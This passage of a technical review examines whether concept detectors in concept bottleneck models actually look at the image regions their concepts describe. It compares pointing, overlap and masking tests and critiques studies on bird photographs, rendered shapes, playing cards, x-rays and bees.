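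In the most careful part of the test, three people annotated each pair of image and phrase, and their annotations also gave a measure of human performance. The main score is the product of two numbers. The first is a correlation, where 1 is perfect, for judging whether what the phrase describes is in the image, and the second is a score from 0 to 100 for outlining it.

| Annotator | Presence | Outlines | Combined score |
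|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.94 | 77.0 | 72.8 |
| SAM 3 | 0.82 | 65.9 | 54.0 |
| SAM 3 with two checking models | 0.87 | 71.1 | 62.3 |

The best earlier system in the test scored 24.6, and SAM 3 scored more than twice that. Adding the checking models closed about half of the remaining gap between SAM 3 and people. For concept labels, the human scores are as important as the model's, because people almost always agreed on whether something is in an image but agreed much less on where it begins and ends.

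Carion and colleagues list several reasons why annotators disagree, most of which concern the phrase being labeled. "Mouse" can mean an animal or a device, and "large" and "cozy" are matters of opinion. Annotators can also reasonably differ on whether a mirror includes its frame. Other disagreements occur when something blocks the view or the picture is blurred. More careful annotators would not settle these cases, so the test compares each of the model's answers with all three human annotations and counts the best match.

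SAM 3 also cannot outline every kind of concept. Given "striped cat", it outlines the cat rather than the stripes, so it suits objects and parts better than textures and colours. When a concept has no agreed boundary, a single outline makes a test of locality look more exact than it is. For example, a detector that responds to a mirror's frame would be right according to one annotator and wrong according to another.

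## Measurements of where concept detectors look in photographs

An annotator who ticks "red mark on the head" for a photograph of a flicker labels the whole image and does not record where the mark is. During training, a concept detector combines the activations at all positions into one number, and the loss depends only on how well this number matches the label. Training therefore does not penalise a detector for responding to other features that predict the label, such as the flicker's spots if they occur together with the red mark.

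Class-level labels make this more likely, because any feature that identifies the species then predicts all of its concepts. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* compares models trained on the two kinds of label. For each concept, it checks whether the detector's activation peaked close to the labelled point of the right body part. The comparison covers only photographs in which the part was visible, the annotator was fairly certain and the model had found the concept. With class-level labels, the peak was in the right place for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. Concepts of the body, wings and tail mostly had their peaks on the head, which is highly distinctive of the species.

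A detector that always peaks on the head gets every head concept right, so the 80% is less impressive than it looks. With instance-level labels, which are assigned to each photograph separately, the figures were 59% for the head, 46% for the body, 8% for the tail and 4% for the legs. These labels helped with the body, but they don't contain the position of a part either.

### Three ways to measure place

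Researchers measure locality in three main ways:

| Measure | What it calculates | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | Whether the highest point of a map lies on the concept | A map, and a point or outline for the concept |
| Overlap | Intersection over union of the highlighted area and the concept | A map, a cut-off for "highlighted", and an outline |
| Masking | How much the concept's score changes when one covers the concept, or something else | An outline and an altered copy of the photograph, but no map |

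Suppose we divide a photograph of a flicker into 100 squares, and the red mark fills 4 of them. The map for "red mark" highlights 16 squares on the head, including these 4. The detector passes the pointing game because the map's highest point is on the mark, and its overlap is 4/16 = 0.25. Suppose also that the detector's score falls from 0.90 to 0.85 when we cover the mark, and from 0.90 to 0.30 when we cover the belly. The detector then depends mainly on the belly, although the map is highest on the mark.

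A map can be wrong in this way even if it shows the network's activations correctly. In a deep network, each position in a late layer can draw on a large part of the image, so a high activation over the head may depend on pixels elsewhere. A saliency method can also make the opposite error. If it tends to trace the outline of any object, it will highlight the whole bird even when the detector responds only to the wing.

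Masking does not require the map, but a black patch, like the grey ones in ACE, may change the detector's score regardless of what it covers. Covering an unrelated region of similar size provides a comparison. If both patches change the score equally, the change is not evidence that the detector uses the region containing the concept.

### Saliency maps of bird concepts

In both jointly and independently trained CBMs, the maps that Margeloiu and colleagues drew for "wing pattern", "leg color" and "bill shape" were not confined to the part of the bird that the concept describes. The concept predictor in an independent model is not trained on the class loss, so the pressure towards leakage in joint training cannot fully explain this.

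Margeloiu and colleagues used plain gradients, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. Agreement among the three methods supports the maps only modestly, because all three rely on the gradient of the concept's value with respect to the pixels and may share a fault. They also averaged some maps over the answers "solid", "spotted" and "striped", which can spread the highlighted area.

The labels were class-level, so the detectors did not need to respond to the wing, and the maps may have been accurate. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* supports this explanation, since the peaks moved when the labels changed, which an unreliable measure alone would not cause. But Margeloiu and colleagues present maps of individual birds without counting how often the maps highlighted areas outside the right part, so their results suggest a problem but do not measure its size.

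### A definition of locality and a worst-case test

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) define locality instead of judging it by eye. The local region $R_j(x)$ of concept $j$ in image $x$ is a smallest set of pixels that is enough to determine whether the concept is present. A detector respects locality if its output depends only on these pixels. If a concept involves the whole image, its local region is the whole image, so every detector respects locality for that concept.

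Their strictest test looks for the pixel changes outside the region that alter the prediction most. With $g_j(x)$ for the predicted value of concept $j$, and $k$ concepts, the worst-case change is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\; \max_{x'}\; \big|g_j(x') - g_j(x)\big|$$

where $x'$ must match $x$ inside $R_j(x)$ but may differ anywhere else. Raman and colleagues call this "locality leakage", but it is not the leakage of class information discussed earlier.

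They applied the test to rendered images of one, two, four or eight objects, each a triangle or a square. The concepts were statements such as "the left object is a square". The shapes were independent, so the object on the right carried no information about the one on the left. Convolutional concept detectors with three to seven layers all learned the concepts perfectly, yet the worst-case change was at least 0.4 for all of them and above 0.9 for those with seven layers. With seven layers, it stayed at 1.0 when the researchers held constant either the number of parameters or how much of the image each position draws on. In fully connected networks, greater depth did not increase the worst-case change, but wider layers tended to.

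Four changes to training or architecture did not solve the problem:

- *Stopping early.* Models trained for 30 or more rounds had perfect concept accuracy and a worst-case change of at least 0.9. No stopping point gave perfect accuracy with a small change.
- *Weight decay*, which keeps the network's weights small. It lowered the change to 0.5 at best, and accuracy fell too.
- *Adversarial training*, which adds deliberately disturbed images to the training set. The change remained between 0.6 and 0.9.
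- *A side channel* from the image to the class. With five or seven layers, the change was still close to 1.

However, a large worst-case change is weak evidence of how a detector behaves on ordinary images. The search can fill the rest of the picture with patterns that no camera or drawing program would produce, and neural networks are known to be sensitive to such patterns. Raman and colleagues also ran a version that penalised large alterations, and it still found slightly altered images with a change near 1. This second result makes the finding more relevant to deliberate attacks, but it doesn't show that the detector for the left object normally uses the object on the right.

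### Covering the right part and the wrong part

The masking test addresses this question more directly. Raman and colleagues covered the region of either the concept itself or an unrelated concept, and recorded the average change in the prediction. On CUB, they blacked out a disc around the labelled point of a body part, except for any pixels closer to another part. They also used COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes with boxes around the objects. The concepts in COCO were ten kinds of object, such as bowls and spoons.

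| Images | Model | Own region covered | Unrelated region covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered shapes | CBM | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| | Concept embedding model | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| | ProbCBM | 0.384 | 0.329 |
| COCO | CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| | Concept embedding model | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| | ProbCBM | 0.024 | 0.008 |
| CUB | CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| | Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| | Concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 |
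| | ProbCBM | 0.008 | 0.007 |

The ordinary CBM responded to the correct shape in the rendered images. Covering that shape changed its prediction by 0.5, as expected if nothing else in the picture reveals the answer, while covering another shape had little effect. Yet the same model had a worst-case change of 1.000, the highest possible, so the two tests measure different things.

On the bird photographs, covering the tail changed the predictions about the tail hardly more than covering some other part did. The changes are small partly because the average includes all 112 concepts, most of which any one bird lacks. A detector for "blue tail", for example, should still give a negative prediction when a brown tail is covered. This does not explain why covering the tail and covering another part have nearly equal effects. In a further test, Raman and colleagues used only tail concepts that the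 model had predicted with at least 75% confidence, and enlarged the mask step by step. Even large masks did not change these predictions much. Filling the masks with average colours instead of black gave similar results.

Raman and colleagues recommend concept embedding models and ProbCBMs where possible, because their worst-case changes on the rendered shapes were lower (0.724 and 0.635). The masking results give little support to this advice. On the rendered shapes, masking the wrong shape changed both models' predictions almost as much as masking the right one, unlike with the ordinary CBM. On COCO, ProbCBM had the best ratio. Covering the object changed its prediction three times as much as covering an unrelated region, but only by 0.024.

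### Why an accurate detector can ignore the concept

The gap between the two columns is widest for the rendered shapes, which are independent, and narrowest for birds, whose markings tend to occur together. A theorem by Raman and colleagues helps to explain this pattern. Suppose a model already recognises some concepts perfectly, and we want to predict another concept $j$ from these alone. We have $s$ rules of the form "if concept $i$ has value $r$, then concept $j$ has value $q$". Each rule is right for at least a share $1-\alpha$ of the images it applies to, and each applies to at least a share $\beta$ of all images. The theorem states that some predictor using only the known concepts has an error of at most

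$$\alpha + (1-\beta)^s$$

The proof constructs a predictor that goes through the rules in order, uses the first one that applies and outputs "absent" if none does. The rules it uses contribute an error of at most $\alpha$. The predictor may be wrong about every image to which no rule applies, but these images make up at most $(1-\beta)^s$ of the total.

For example, suppose 95% of birds with a spotted belly have a red mark on the head, and 95% of birds without spots lack one. A detector that responds only to the spots can then predict the red mark with 95% accuracy without using any pixels from the head.

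The general bound depends on two unstated assumptions. Multiplying the factors $(1-\beta)$ is valid only if the rules apply independently. If a spotted belly and a spotted breast always occur together, a rule about the breast covers no birds that a rule about the belly doesn't already cover. The proof also assumes that a rule is equally reliable on the images that earlier rules did not cover. Without these assumptions, the same procedure still has an error of at most $s\alpha$ plus the share of images to which no rule applies. This bound is weaker but still supports the main point. The theorem shows that an accurate detector of this kind exists, but not that training will find it.

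If correlated concepts are the cause, training on more varied combinations should help. Raman and colleagues tested this with a third measure, the largest difference in a concept's predicted value between images with the same true value. When they trained on half of the available concept combinations instead of a quarter, the difference fell to 0.06 for the rendered shapes and 0.14 for CUB and COCO. But they removed combinations by removing the images that showed them, so the improvement may also come from having more training images. The measure also does not isolate where the detector looks, since two photographs of birds with brown wings can differ in the wings as well as around them.

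### Important concepts that are absent

In *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025) tested whether the concepts that matter most in a post-hoc CBM are present in the photograph, and whether the model locates them. They used the 112 CUB concepts to rebuild Yuksekgonul and colleagues' model, in which each concept value is a projection onto a CAV.

The importance of a concept for a prediction is its value multiplied by its weight for the predicted class. The *concept existence metric* is the share of the most important concepts that are labeled as present. Over all test photographs, it was 49.3% for the most important concept and 41.2% for the top five. For the most important concept, it rose to 55.4% over the photographs that the model classified correctly. In one photograph of an American Redstart, the most important concept was "white throat",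 although the bird's throat was black.

When Aysel and colleagues ranked the concepts by CAV value alone, the top concept was present in 84.3% of the photographs. Many of the absent concepts therefore reached the top only after their values were multiplied by the weights.

Some of these may not be mistakes, because a projection can be negative, and a negative value multiplied by a negative weight adds to the class score. In the earlier example, "white back" had a weight of −2 for the flicker. If its value were −0.5, it would add 1 to the flicker score, and a fair reading would be "flicker, because it does not have a white back". The existence metric counts this as an error, and it would be one if the explanation showed the user only the words "white back".

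The *concept location metric* is a more lenient version of the pointing game. Aysel and colleagues weighted the backbone's activation maps by each concept's CAV, much as Visual-TCAV does, and checked whether the brightest part of the result contained the labelled centre of the matching body part. This test needs only a centre point, whereas an overlap score would need an outline of every concept. They left out 23 concepts, such as overall size and shape, that don't describe a particular part.

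| Share of the image counted as bright | Expected for a random area | Part's centre inside, top concept |
|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 1/4 | 25.0% | 33.4% |
| 1/2 | 50.0% | 59.0% |

The model did only slightly better than a randomly placed area. Even this small advantage may overstate how well it locates concepts, because photographers tend to put the bird in the middle, and a map that always highlighted the middle would also beat chance. The objection that saliency maps are unreliable applies less here, because the concept value in this model is a weighted sum of averaged activations, which the map divides exactly among the positions. The map still cannot show which pixels the activation at each position depended on.

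Aysel and colleagues expect that a CBM trained with concept labels for every image would do better. The masking results on CUB make it doubtful that such a model would locate concepts better, at least with class-level labels.

### Location from CLIP scores for patches

Researchers have tried to improve locality without asking people to outline every concept. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, take the missing location signal from CLIP. Their model, LCBM, uses concepts made of an attribute and a part, such as "black beak", and learns as follows:

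1. It cuts each training image into patches, and CLIP scores every patch for every concept.
2. Each concept has a prototype, a vector for what the concept typically looks like in the backbone's features. For each patch, only the prototypes of the concepts with the highest CLIP scores take part in an additional task, predicting the class. This teaches them to represent recognisable local features.
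3. The similarity between a prototype and each patch becomes a target map for the concept. A loss then pushes the map of how much each patch influences the concept's value towards this target.

To test the model, Jeon and colleagues marked the body parts in a sample of photographs and drew Grad-CAM maps for the concepts. They also blacked out the marked region and recorded how much of the concept's score remained. The skin photographs in the table have lesions marked instead of body parts.

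| Photographs | Model | Marked point highlighted | Overlap | Score remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Label-free CBM | 65.3% | 0.283 | 87.2% |
| | LCBM | 72.4% | 0.297 | 79.3% |
| ImageNet animals | Label-free CBM | 56.9% | 0.263 | 93.6% |
| | LCBM | 82.4% | 0.286 | 88.4% |
| Skin diseases | Label-free CBM | 86.6% | 0.353 | 80.9% |
| | LCBM | 84.6% | 0.369 | 65.8% |

In the animal photographs, the highlighted area contained the marked point far more often, but the overlap hardly rose. This suggests that the highlighted areas had grown, because a larger area is more likely to contain any given point. In a fourth collection, of car photographs, the overlap also rose substantially, from 0.182 to 0.304.

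The influence map that LCBM adjusts during training is essentially a Grad-CAM map, so better Grad-CAM maps afterwards partly result from training on the measure itself. The masking results are stronger evidence, and they show a more modest gain. On CUB, almost four fifths of the average concept score remained after the part was covered. The test also did not cover an unrelated region for comparison, so some of the drop may come from adding a black box to the image rather than from hiding the part.

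LCBM was at least as accurate as the label-free CBM on three of the four collections and practically equal on the animals. It was between 0.7 and 2 percentage points less accurate than VLG-CBM, which learns from boxes drawn by an object detector. VLG-CBM did not have good locality despite those boxes, since 90.4% of its concept score on CUB remained after masking. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that LCBM inherits CLIP's biases and that CLIP is not designed to recognise such detailed concepts.

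### Separating the object from its context in CLIP

*Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) shows how serious these biases can be. It takes a class and a part that belongs to it, and compares CLIP's scores for the part on three sets of photographs. On CUB, the average score was 15.58 when the part was visible, 15.61 when the bird was of the same species but the part was not visible, and 12.73 for a different species without the part. Photographs without the part scored higher than those with it in half of the comparisons on CUB and in 40% of those on ImageNet objects.

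CLIP's score for a part thus depended more on the class than on whether the part was visible. However, the researchers point out that photographs with a missing part are more often close-ups, which may raise the score.

Their remedy, CHILI, does not retrain CLIP. CLIP's image encoder is a transformer with many attention heads, components that each collect information from all patches of the image. Apart from a small remainder, the CLIP score is a sum of contributions, one for every head and patch. Some heads respond mainly where the object is, and others to its surroundings. To tell them apart, CHILI runs a probe dataset with outlined concepts through the network and gives each head the weight

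$$w = \mathbb{E}\big[1 - e^{-\alpha\,\mathrm{IoU}}\big]$$

where IoU is the overlap between the head's map and the true outline, and $\alpha$ is a constant. A head whose map never touches the concept gets a weight of 0. The method also smooths each map to remove isolated bright spots, which transformers produce at positions that have little to do with the content there. The new concept score is the weighted sum of the smoothed contributions. The location signal thus comes from people's outlines.

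The gain was small. Kazmierczak and colleagues used the AUC, where 0.5 is chance, to measure how well the score separates photographs with the part from photographs of the same class without it. The AUC rose from 0.485 to 0.533 on CUB, from 0.495 to 0.596 on ImageNet and from 0.550 to 0.587 on MonumAI, a collection of photographs of monuments. The overlap with outlined parts on ImageNet rose from 46.2% to 47.7%. CBMs built on the new scores were slightly less accurate at predicting the class, losing 0.15 percentage points on CUB, 0.75 on ImageNet and 0.33 on MonumAI.

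With an AUC of 0.533, a CBM still does little better than chance at detecting whether the part is visible. CHILI assigns a single weight to each head, but one head may respond to the object in some images and to the context in others. It also does not account for the indirect effects of earlier layers on later ones. Information about the surroundings can therefore enter the score through highly weighted heads.

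### Shrinking the area a concept can use

Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Your Concepts*, use no location signal at all, only the assumption that most concepts occupy a small area. Their concept locator keeps a map of activations for each concept and finds its highest point $(\mu_x, \mu_y)$. It then multiplies the activation at every position $(u,v)$ by

$$m(u,v) = \exp\left(-\frac{(u-\mu_x)^2 + (v-\mu_y)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

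This factor is 1 at the highest point and falls towards 0 with distance from it. The size of the area depends on $\sigma$. This value starts large, so that the model can learn from nearly the whole image, and shrinks during training. An additional loss penalises activations that the mask removes.

The loss in accuracy was again small. On CUB, the model with the locator identified species with 76.1% accuracy, compared with 76.7% for an ordinary network. Its accuracy was 2.8 points lower than the ordinary network's on ImageNet and 0.8 points higher on Places, a collection of scenes.

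Wan and colleagues measured location error on CUB by comparing each concept's activations with what they would be if centred on the labelled body part. The error fell from 6.892 to 0.959. Weaker activations may explain part of the drop, since total activation also fell, from 3.902 to 2.604. In a study with 20 participants, satisfaction with the explanations rose from 0.153 to 0.317.

The mask guarantees that the activations are concentrated, but not that they are in the right place. If the spots on the belly predict the red mark better than the mark itself, the activations will peak on the belly and the mask will shrink around that peak. Wan and colleagues mention this risk for concepts with misleading correlations. Even activations confined to the head would not show that the detector relies on the head, because a position in the map can depend on pixels far outside the mask. Testing this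 would require covering the head in the photograph.

Combining the locator with random backgrounds, like those in the pasted-fox experiments, might keep the mask from covering the scenery, but it would not separate the belly from the head, because both belong to the same bird.

### When the rest of the image is relevant

Locality is the wrong requirement for some concepts. A bird's size in a photograph is hard to judge without something to compare it with, and its overall shape depends on the whole outline. A concept such as "grassland" describes the background. The CUB concept "bill shorter than head" requires looking at both the bill and the head, so a test that accepts only the bill would penalise a detector for correctly comparing the two.

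The methods differ in how they handle concepts that involve the whole image. Raman and colleagues define the local region so that it grows until it contains everything needed, which makes their test uninformative for these concepts. Aysel and colleagues leave them out. The concept locator confines them to a small area, and Wan and colleagues accept that its assumption may fail for backgrounds.

Context can also help with a concept that has a definite location. A brown patch may be recognisable as a wing only because it is attached to a bird, so a detector can reasonably use the rest of the bird to find the wing and then use the wing's pixels to determine its colour. Such a detector would fail a strict test of locality, because covering the body would change its output, but it would pass a test that changes only the wing's colour.

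Hidden parts are harder to judge. If a branch covers a bird's tail, predicting the tail's colour from the breast is sensible, and CUB's class-level labels reward it. Kazmierczak and colleagues also note that context can be useful for classification, which may be why accuracy dropped slightly on ImageNet and MonumAI when they reduced its influence. Relying on such cues is no problem for someone who only wants to know the species, but Raman and colleagues object that the prediction then reflects the properties of other parts of the bird. The explanation "because of its white tail" would be misleading even if the hidden tail really is white, since the evidence came from the breast.

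## Experiments that run the same test on synthetic images and on photographs

When Raman and colleagues covered parts of images, an ordinary CBM responded to the right part on rendered shapes but hardly distinguished it from other parts on bird photographs. The bird photographs also had more concepts, less reliable labels and markings that tend to occur together, so their realism may not have caused the difference. The other studies that ran one test on both kinds of image have the same problem.

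### Shapes that always appear together

Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, studied what a network learns when two concepts nearly always occur together. They rendered scenes with two to four 3D shapes, chosen from cubes, spheres, cylinders, cones, toruses (rings) and icospheres (balls made of flat triangles). Each dataset had 10,000 images, and the researchers controlled the correlation between one pair of shapes. A correlation of 0 means the two shapes are independent, and 1 means every image shows both or neither. The researchers trained only the part of a CBM that predicts concepts, and tested it on new images in which no shapes were correlated.

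In one series of datasets, the correlation between torus and icosphere rose from 0 to 1. Accuracy stayed the same for the torus but dropped for the icosphere once the correlation reached about 0.9. If each shape is in half of the images, a correlation of 0.9 means only 5% of the images show one shape without the other, so a network trained on 10,000 images has about 500 from which to learn the difference. With less training data, the drop began at lower correlations.

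At a correlation of 1, neither shape appears in the training images without the other. Heidemann and colleagues trained networks on all 15 possible pairs, five of which are in the table.

| Pair that always occurs together | Accuracy, first shape | Accuracy, second shape |
|---|---|---|
| Torus and icosphere | 99.5% | 43.1% |
| Torus and cube | 100.0% | 44.0% |
| Cone and icosphere | 87.1% | 57.8% |
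| Torus and cone | 77.5% | 67.2% |
| Sphere and icosphere | 72.5% | 72.0% |

The 43.1% accuracy for the icosphere is below chance, probably because the detector responded to the torus instead. If test images with two, three and four different shapes are equally common, the torus and icosphere are both present or both absent in only 44% of them, because each shape takes a place that the other could have had. A detector that responded only to the torus would therefore be right about the icosphere 44% of the time. In pairs where both accuracies are around 70%, the detectors probably responded to a mixture of the two shapes.

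The correlation also affected shapes outside the pair. When the cube always appeared with the torus, accuracy for the cylinder fell to 77.2%, although the cylinder was not correlated with anything. Heidemann and colleagues suspect that a network normally learns shared features for cubes and cylinders, and that these are missing if it never learns the cube. Training a separate network for each shape raised the cylinder's accuracy in this case by 21.1 percentage points, which supports their explanation.

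Test images without correlations are rarely available for photographs, so the researchers looked for other signs of the problem. They took a network trained on half of the images, with a correlation of 0.89 between torus and icosphere. On test images with the same correlation, its accuracy looked normal for both shapes. Three other tests revealed the weakness:

- *Removal*: render the scene again without the icosphere and check whether the prediction changes to "absent".
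- *Pointing game*: check whether the highest point of a saliency map lies on the icosphere.
- *Agreement*: compare the accuracy on images that show both or neither of the two shapes with the accuracy on images that show only one.

### Bird markings and traffic signs

Heidemann and colleagues then applied the agreement test to the 112 concepts of CUB. As with the shapes, when two concepts were strongly correlated, such as a yellow belly and a yellow breast, detectors were less accurate on photographs with only one of them. They report that the accuracy gap was largest for correlations near 1 and −1, but only one pair had a correlation below −0.6, compared with 119 pairs above 0.6.

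Wrong labels can produce the same gap even if the detectors are perfect. If two markings agree in 98% of the photographs and 1% of the labels for each marking are wrong, the labels differ in about 4% of the photographs, half of the time only because one label is wrong. A perfect detector for one of the markings would match its label on only about 75% of the photographs where the labels differ, but on nearly all the others. The test is more reliable on the shapes because their labels are exact.

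CUB's labels are class-level, so the test also compares different species, and species with only one of the two markings may be harder to recognise for other reasons.

The third collection contained 50,000 photographs of 43 kinds of German traffic sign. The researchers defined 43 concepts, such as colours, shapes and numbers, and assigned them to whole classes of sign. Many of these concepts always occur together. For example, the stop sign is the only octagonal sign and the only one with the word "stop". As a result, only 18 of the 903 possible pairs had enough varied examples for the test, and only two of these had a correlation above 0.6. The gap again seemed larger for strongly correlated pairs, but this is weak evidence because there were so few pairs.

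Heidemann and colleagues also edited photographs by hand for one pair, the numbers 1 and 2, to remove each number. The agreement test had suggested that the detector for 2 was weaker, but removing the 1 hardly changed either prediction, while removing the 2 changed both. On the rendered shapes, by contrast, all the tests had pointed to the same faulty detector. Heidemann and colleagues suggest that other features of the signs are involved, which comparing two concepts at a time cannot detect.

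Their remedy is to give more weight during training to images that show only one of two correlated concepts. With a correlation of 0.88 between torus and icosphere, a weight of 12 raised accuracy for the icosphere from 93.4% to 97.0%. With a correlation of 0.94, a weight of 14 raised it from 71.9% to 80.6%. The method cannot help at a correlation of 1, because no images show only one of the two concepts.

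Heidemann and colleagues tested this only on shapes, with one correlated pair per dataset. In CUB, a photograph may show both concepts of one pair but only one concept of another, and they expect such data to need more complex weighting. Wrong labels are another obstacle. In the example with two markings, half of the photographs given extra weight would be mislabeled.

### Playing cards and chest x-rays

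*Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* examines the same problem with playing cards. Each rendered image shows three cards on a random background. The cards are the concepts, and the class is the hand in Three Card Poker, such as a pair or a flush. The researchers made three versions with 10,000 images each:

- *Random cards*: any three of the 52 cards.
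- *Poker cards*: all hands are equally common, so combinations that make a rare hand recur often.
- *Class-level cards*: one fixed combination for each of the six hands, using 11 different cards in total.

The researchers traced each concept's score back to the pixels and measured what share of the positive relevance on the three cards lay on the right card. A detector that treated the cards alike would have a share of 33%.

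| Version | Positive relevance on the right card | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random cards and poker cards | Mostly 70–80% | 99.9% |
| Class-level cards | Low for most cards, high for three | 99.99% |
| Poker cards, network trained without concept labels | About 30–40% | 50.3% |

Concept accuracy was highest in the version where most detectors relied on the wrong cards. This happened because some class-level cards always appear together. The two and four of hearts both occur only in the straight flush, so a detector for the two can rely on the four and still always be right. The four of clubs occurs in two hands, alongside different cards in each, and its detector did rely on the right card.

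The five of clubs also had a high share, but the researchers do not count this as a success, because the detectors for other cards relied on it too. That seems too strict, since the fault is in those other detectors. The five of clubs is the only card that distinguishes the pair from the hand without a combination, so it makes sense that its own detector relied on it.

For photographs, the researchers used CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest x-rays. The 13 concepts were findings such as fractures, fluid in the lungs and pacemakers. Software had extracted the training labels from written reports. The researchers counted uncertain findings as present and unmentioned ones as absent, so some of these labels must be wrong. Radiologists had labelled the test images directly, and two radiologists had outlined the findings. Concept accuracy was 75.2%, compared with 99.9% on the cards.

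The share of positive relevance inside the outlines reached just under 40% at best. This figure is not comparable with the 70–80% on the cards, because the share for the cards leaves out the background, while the share for the x-rays is measured against the whole image. If an outline covers 5% of an x-ray and receives 30% of the relevance, it gets six times what an even spread would give it. A 75% share on a card is only 2.25 times what an even spread would give. The researchers also used different saliency methods, layer-wise relevance propagation for the cards and Guided Grad-CAM for the x-rays.

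Negative relevance, which counts against a concept, is a better reason for concern. On the cards, only 10–30% of it lay on the right card. On the x-rays, the outlined areas received almost equal shares of the positive and negative relevance, so the maps do not show that these areas mainly supported the finding.

To test class-level labels on x-rays, the researchers selected images with the most common combination of three, four or five findings. The maps for different findings in the same x-ray looked almost identical with these labels, whereas they had differed clearly with the original labels. Measured by relevance share, the original labels did better for some findings, including collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis), and the class-level labels did better for lung opacity. The researchers suggest that the class-level models used the opaque areas to predict every finding, which would favour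 lung opacity.

The class-level sets were also much smaller, with 44,974, 21,760 and 636 images, compared with 223,414 in the original training set. Less data could by itself make the maps worse, and a random sample of 636 x-rays with varied findings would have shown by how much. The cards avoid this problem because all three versions have the same number of images.

The researchers conclude that CBMs need accurate concept labels and varied combinations of concepts. The card experiment supports the need for varied combinations, but it does not test the need for accurate labels because all its labels were correct. Flipping some of them would have been an easy way to test this.

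### Expert rules for invented patterns and for bees

An expert might explain that a bee is a bumble bee because its body is fuzzy and its hind legs do not have dense hair. FLUENT, a method by Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, chooses between rules of this kind. Experts write the rules, and each rule belongs to one class. For a new image, FLUENT takes the classifier's answer $\hat\ell$ and the yes-or-no answers $\hat c_i$ of separately trained concept detectors. Both can be wrong, so it scores each rule $r$ by

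$$w(r) = P(\hat\ell \mid \ell_r) \sum_{c \,\text{ satisfying }\, r}\; \prod_{i \,\text{ in }\, r} P(\hat c_i \mid c_i)\, P(c_i)$$

Here $\ell_r$ is the rule's class, and $c$ runs over the combinations of present and absent concepts that satisfy the rule. $P(c_i)$ is the frequency of each state of a concept. The other probabilities are error rates measured on labelled images. For example, $P(\hat c_i \mid c_i)$ might be the probability that a detector finds dense hair on legs that have none. Dividing a rule's score by the sum of all the rules' scores gives its confidence.

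Suppose the classifier labels each group of bees correctly 90% of the time and assigns them to each of the two wrong groups 5% of the time. Two thirds of the bees have fuzzy bodies and one third have dense leg hair, and the detector for each trait is right 90% of the time. The classifier correctly labels a photograph of a bumble bee, but the detectors find both a fuzzy body and dense leg hair.

| Factor | Bumble bee: fuzzy, no dense leg hair | Hairy-legged bee: fuzzy, dense leg hair |
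|---|---|---|
| Classifier answers "bumble bee" | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Detector finds a fuzzy body | 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.60 | 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.60 |
| Detector finds dense leg hair | 0.1 × 2/3 = 0.067 | 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.30 |
| Score | 0.036 | 0.009 |

FLUENT chooses the bumble bee rule with about 80% confidence, so the classifier's answer outweighs the faulty detector. If someone had measured the leg-hair detector on easier pictures, where it was right 98% of the time, the scores would be 0.0072 and 0.0098, and FLUENT would choose the wrong rule. The method therefore needs error rates that hold for the images it explains.

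Mirhaji and colleagues tested FLUENT with 12 pretrained backbones. Their synthetic images showed abstract patterns on a tiled background, with 16 concepts, three invented classes and two rules per class. The photographs showed three groups of bees, with four concepts and one rule per group. The table compares the classifier's accuracy with how often the chosen rule belongs to the correct class. The two versions of ResNet-50 differ in their pretraining.

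| Backbone | Synthetic: classifier | Synthetic: rule's class | Bees: classifier | Bees: rule's class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, older training | 39.0% | 85.3% | 91.2% | 87.8% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 51.0% | 77.7% | 87.0% | 66.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 40.3% | 67.3% | 84.7% | 62.8% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 99.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 85.8% |
| Swin-B, larger pretraining | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.7% | 98.2% |

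On the synthetic images, the rules improved on the three weak classifiers by 26.7 to 46.3 percentage points. For the other nine backbones, the difference was at most 0.7 points. On the bee photographs, the rules' predictions were less accurate than the classifier's for all 12 backbones, by 1.5 to 21.8 points.

A model that classified images well did not always have accurate concept detectors. A ConvNeXt V2-L without supervised fine-tuning classified 94.7% of the synthetic images correctly, but its concept detectors were right only 56.9% of the time, and FLUENT found the correct rule for 54.0% of the images. With fine-tuning, the detectors were right 93.3% of the time, and FLUENT found the correct rule for 93.7% of the images.

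Mirhaji and colleagues suggest that the detectors' error rates did not apply to the bee photographs. They had measured those rates on selected examples, while the test photographs came from the field, where a leg may be hidden or a bee may not be carrying pollen. The classifiers' measured error rates were also inaccurate for the test photographs. ResNet-152 was right on 73.1% of the images used to measure its errors but on 84.7% of the test photographs, so FLUENT gave the classifier too little weight and could overrule correct answers. On the synthetic images, the two accuracies were close, at 41.5% and 40.3%.

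The length of the rules may also have mattered. Each concept in a rule multiplies the rule's score by a number below 1, and Mirhaji and colleagues warn that this can favour shorter rules. The six synthetic rules contain eight concepts each, so length gives none of them an advantage. Among the bee rules, the one for green metallic sweat bees contains four concepts (pollen on the hind legs, a green head and thorax, no fuzzy body and no dense leg hair), while the other two contain two each.

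With the error rates from the example, and with pollen and green colouring each present on a third of the bees, a single mistake can make the long rule lose. Suppose the classifier and every detector except the one for a fuzzy body give the right answer for a photograph of a green bee. The green bee rule scores 0.0016 and the bumble bee rule scores 0.018, about 11 times as high. The bumble bee rule doesn't include pollen or green colouring, so detecting them has no effect on its score. A calculation that used all the evidence would also multiply in the probability of these two detections, which would reduce the lead to about 1.5 to 1.

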